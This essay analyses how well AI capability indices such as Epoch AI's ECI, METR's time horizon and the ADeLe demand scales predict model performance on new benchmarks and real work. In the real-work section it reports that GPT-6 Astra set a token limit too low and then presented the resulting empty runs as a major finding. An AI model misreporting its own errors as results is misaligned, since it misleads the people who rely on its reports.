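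An index should also predict performance on new tasks better than simpler measures do, such as a model's release date, its training compute or its score on one good benchmark. Release date is a serious alternative because models improve at many things over time. If an index and a new measure each correlate with release date at 0.9 and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so the index will seem to account for 66% of the variance in the new measure. Kearns ruled out one such alternative, model size, which predicted scores on hidden tasks much less well than scores on the other tasks did.

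### Filling gaps in the table

Ho and colleagues checked the equation behind the ECI by cross-validation. They divided the scores into ten parts, fit the equation to nine of them, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. The predictions typically missed by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 27 for guessing the overall average every time.

The 86% of variance that the equation explains seems to refer to these hidden scores, which makes it more impressive than the same figure for scores used in the fit. The same results include AIC, which combines the error on the fitted scores with the number of parameters. Working backwards from AIC gives a typical error of only 7 points on those scores.

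Another check in the paper comes closer to testing whether scores predict performance on unfamiliar benchmarks. Ho and colleagues split benchmarks from 2024 onwards into those on which a leading developer had published a result and those on which none had. They estimated each model's capability from nine benchmarks in the first group and again from ten in the second. To put both estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both sets, and they repeated the procedure with different shared benchmarks.

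Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report than on other benchmarks. This gap equals about 3 ECI points, or two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference as large (the average p-value was 0.22). The index therefore generalized fairly well to tests that developers had less reason to prepare for. However, this check would miss any benefit that all models shared, and developers may also train for benchmarks they never mention.

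Scores on a completely new benchmark are harder to predict, because the equation requires the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which nobody knows until several models have taken it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the S-curve is almost flat.

The Remote Labor Index shows how much the choice of slope matters. It tests whether AI systems can complete freelance projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. At 14 points a year, the ECI of the best models would rise by about 10.5 points in those nine months. From a starting score of 2.5%, the equation then predicts about 6% with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 19% with ARC-AGI's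 slope of 0.21. The actual result was within that range, but a forecaster in October 2025 would have had little basis for choosing between the two slopes.

### Training compute as a predictor

Before the ECI, researchers tried to connect benchmark scores to training compute. The usual way to find such a scaling law is to train a series of models with the same methods and different amounts of compute, which is expensive. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use existing models instead. As Ho and colleagues describe the approach, it has two steps:

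1. Summarise models' benchmark scores with a handful of principal components, which together account for much of the variance.
2. Within a family of models, relate each component to the logarithm of training compute by a straight line.

If a developer then trains a larger model in the same family, researchers can forecast the model's components from its compute, and its benchmark scores from those components. Using a composite score is similar to keeping only the first component.

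Later work has gone in different directions. The latent-variable study of 2025 separated the amount of training data from model size, which a single total for compute combines. Ho and colleagues dropped the assumption about compute altogether. Their equation sees only benchmark scores, and they compared the resulting capabilities with compute afterwards:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units, which is about 9 ECI points. Among leading models, b also rose by about 0.30 units a year, so developers gained around 7 ECI points a year without any extra compute.

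Compute alone is therefore a poor way to compare models of different ages. With the same compute, a model trained two years later should score about 14 points higher, which is as much as the best models currently gain in a year. That estimate is rough, because each Llama family had only four models and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Depending on the family, the yearly gain at fixed compute could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 ECI points. A composite score avoids this problem by measuring what training achieved, but it requires a finished model.

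### Predicting how long a task models can complete

METR's time horizon is a useful outside check because it measures the length of tasks a model can complete, mostly in software, instead of the share of questions it gets right. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between the composite score and the logarithm of the time horizon, using a random sample of about 60% of the models that had both, and tested the line on the rest.

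The composite explained 85% of the variance in horizon among the held-out models, while GPQA Diamond explained 75%. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Some predicted worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. SWE-bench Verified was one of them, even though it tests software skills. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon, and a near-perfect fit is much easier to get with so few.

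The composite's lead over GPQA Diamond is also uncertain. The comparison seems to have covered about 26 models, which leaves about ten for the test. With ten models, a result of 85% is compatible with a true figure from about 50% to 96%. Ho and colleagues also did not test whether release date predicts the time horizon as well as the ECI does, though both the ECI and the time horizon have risen steadily over time. The result is good evidence that the ECI tracks the length of software tasks models can do, but weak evidence that it does so better than release date or one well-chosen benchmark.

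The fitted relationship, in minutes, was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives a time horizon of about three hours. The horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in capability, or 4.5 ECI points. This agrees with Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 points meant roughly one doubling, though Epoch AI states that rule only for the time when the index launched.

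GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, 16 points above GPT-5. If the relationship between ECI score and time horizon still holds, its horizon should be between 28 and 36 hours, depending on whether the horizon doubles every 5 points or every 4.5. This is an extrapolation, because the original data contained no models nearly that capable. Ho and colleagues' long-range forecast was also very uncertain. For October 2028, they projected a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

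Checking such predictions requires tasks that take people days or weeks. Epoch AI and METR launched a benchmark with very long tasks, MirrorCode, in June 2026. Models must rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, with time limits that can run to weeks. By early July the best model had scored 56%, according to Stewart.

### Learning from experience

A typical benchmark measures how well a model does a task without letting it learn from earlier attempts. Epoch AI's board-game test, EBR-bench, does let models learn from repeated play, but its July 2026 results showed little sign that they do.

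People with high IQs are normally expected to learn a complex game faster than others, so the analogy between IQ and ECI could mislead here. A higher ECI may well go with better play in the first game, but the index cannot predict which model will learn fastest if none of them learns. The results don't support an employer's expectation that a model with a high ECI will learn a job over time.

Newer models do play games better than older ones. Stewart reports that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A rising index would have given some reason to expect that improvement. The board game instead tests whether a single model improves through its own experience, which is closer to what people mean by learning on the job.

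### Real work

Epoch AI has also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with 65% each. Their ECI scores in Lee's comparison were 164 and 166, so the index correctly predicted that they would do about equally well. This is only weak evidence for the index, since two leading models released close together might tie on many things anyway. A stronger test would compare models with very different ECI scores and check whether the scores predicted the size of the gap in their performance.

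The ECI also can't be used to predict that the level would be 65% rather than 95%. Hong and colleagues stress that an output meeting 65% of the requirements is still a failure, because an employer would reject it or send it back. Their models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work requiring judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, despite having many good examples to follow.

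Requirements like these can make usefulness rise much less smoothly than an index. If a task has ten independent requirements and the work must meet all of them, a model that meets each one 65% of the time will produce acceptable work about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement, the figure is about 35%, and at 98% it is about 82%. A model could therefore improve for a long time with little practical effect and then suddenly become useful. Something like this has happened with one of Epoch AI's tasks, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 now usually succeeds on the first try, so the researchers removed the task from the test and partly automated it in their daily work.

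Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic effects. Benchmarks often measure progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people, they overrepresent tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. Only the last is gaming, so an index built from easily graded tasks could overstate how well models do messy work even if no developer trained for the tests.

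*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two newer models and four others on Epoch AI's work in November. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the ECI.

The index seems to predict performance on freelance work less well. In the July results from the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The ECI equation would predict the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 if their ECI scores were 5 points apart, using ARC-AGI's slope, or 13 points apart, using WeirdML's. GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than one point below Fable 5 on the ECI. The freelance test used ordinary GPT-5.5, which may be weaker than the Pro version, but unless it is several points weaker, the index would not have predicted such a large gap.

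Some of these errors follow a pattern that a more detailed score can capture. GPT-6 Astra, for example, led Fable 5.1 on the general index but not on the software engineering one. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. The next version of the model thus showed the same relative weakness on a new benchmark, a result that could be anticipated from the software engineering index but not from the general one.

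### Predicting success from what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose a different starting point. Their method, ADeLe, which they published in Nature in 2026, first works out what each task requires and only then looks at how well models do. It works as follows:

1. Experts write a rubric for each of 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as attention, comprehension and reasoning, and several kinds of knowledge. They also include how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person.
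2. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each test question and uses the rubrics to rate its demands.
3. The model under test answers the questions. Plotting its success rate against the level of demand on each scale shows where it starts to fail, and the 18 curves make up its profile.
4. For each tested model, the researchers train a prediction program, called an assessor, on the demand ratings and on which questions that model got right. Given the ratings of a new question, the assessor estimates the chance that the model will answer it correctly.

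A single difficulty value for a whole benchmark hides how much its questions can differ in the abilities they require. For example, a question about a drug dose might require a lot of applied science and arithmetic but very little understanding of what other people are thinking.

The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The ADeLe Team reports these results for 15 models, of which the table shows five:

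| Model | New questions from tasks used in training the assessor | Tasks left out of that training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Accuracy fell only slightly on the tasks left out, so the ratings carry information that transfers from one task to another. These tasks were new to the assessor, but the models may have seen a lot of similar material in training. AUROC measures only how well the assessor ranks questions by the model's chance of success, so it could be high even if every estimated chance were 20 percentage points too high.

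ADeLe's average of 0.80 is lower than the result of Hardy and colleagues, whose single general factor ranked right answers above wrong ones 90% of the time. But their method estimated each question's difficulty from other models' answers to it. ADeLe has a major advantage on genuinely new tasks because it needs only the text of a question, so it can make a prediction even if no model has attempted that question.

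Zhou and colleagues also connect the rating of how unusual a question is with leaked questions and excessive training for benchmarks, since a model can rely more on memory when a question resembles many others. If a model succeeds on common questions but fails on unusual ones that are otherwise equally demanding, its profile will show the difference, while a composite score counts success on both kinds of question equally.

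### The objection to factors taken from a group of models

The ADeLe Team criticizes factor analysis and the ECI mainly because their results depend on which models and tests happen to be available. Psychologists could spend decades assembling a varied set of tests because human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but AI models change every few months, and the tests change with them. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić found one, and Burnham found two components. The team attributes most of this disagreement to differences in models and to narrow sets of benchmarks.

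The ECI also depends on other models' results. An ADeLe profile uses only one model's results and the ratings of the questions, so other companies' releases don't affect it.

This objection is fair in principle but a fairly small problem for the ECI in practice. Epoch AI says that new data may shift existing scores slightly, and the yearly trend held up when Ho and colleagues left out benchmarks at random. A more serious limitation is that factors are little help in predicting performance on an unfamiliar task. For example, an index of 165 can't be used to predict how a model will do on a new kind of work until someone has measured how hard that work is for other models.

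The team also argues that models can't have both very uneven abilities and only one to three underlying capabilities. This goes too far, because a factor that accounts for 77% of the variance still leaves 23% for unevenness. Having 18 separate scales doesn't refute a general factor either, since models that score high on one scale may usually score high on the others.

ADeLe also depends on human choices. The researchers decided which abilities to rate, and they acknowledge that every such list reflects the culture of the people who made it. They have found that the initial choice of list matters little as long as researchers build predictive models on top of it, so good predictions are not evidence that these 18 abilities are the real components of intelligence.

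The ADeLe team says that a single dimension has limited predictive power and that adding others improves it substantially. Still, one dimension can predict quite well, as ADeLe's scale for how long a task would take a person did. METR's time horizon relies on a similar idea, but it uses measurements of how long people take, whereas ADeLe estimates the time from a rubric.

The team also used the ratings to check 14 benchmarks, comparing the abilities that each benchmark's designers claimed to measure with those that its questions actually tested. The validity score was the number of abilities on both lists divided by the total number on either. SciBench, a set of college science problems, scored highest at 40%, and nine of the 14 scored zero. A benchmark that scored zero still tested some abilities, but none that its designers had claimed. A composite of such benchmarks may still predict performance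 well, but their names are a poor guide to what it is predicting.

### When one number is enough

A composite works best for comparing models that are far apart. In Lee's data, GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points above its general index in mathematics and 2 below it in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 scored 3 above its own in software engineering. If such deviations are independent between models and typically about 3 points, a buyer choosing between two models by the general index would pick the wrong one for a particular field about 32% of the time when they were 2 points apart. The error rate would fall to 12% with a gap of 5 points and 1% with a gap of 10. The general index is good enough for ruling out clearly weaker models, but a separate index for the field or a trial on the buyer's own work is better for choosing among the leaders.

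A single composite score is also practical for tracking progress over several years. It needs only published averages, whereas ADeLe needs a model's result on each question, which testers often don't release. ADeLe's current version dates from March 2025, and its team says it needs updating for today's much stronger models and agents.

A profile is worth the extra work when someone needs to know which tasks a model will fail. A composite might help estimate that a model will get 80% of a company's cases right, but not which cases to check first. If the assessor has an AUROC of 0.80 and its estimates follow bell curves, checking the riskiest fifth of those cases would catch about half of the errors, compared with a fifth of the errors if the cases were picked at random.
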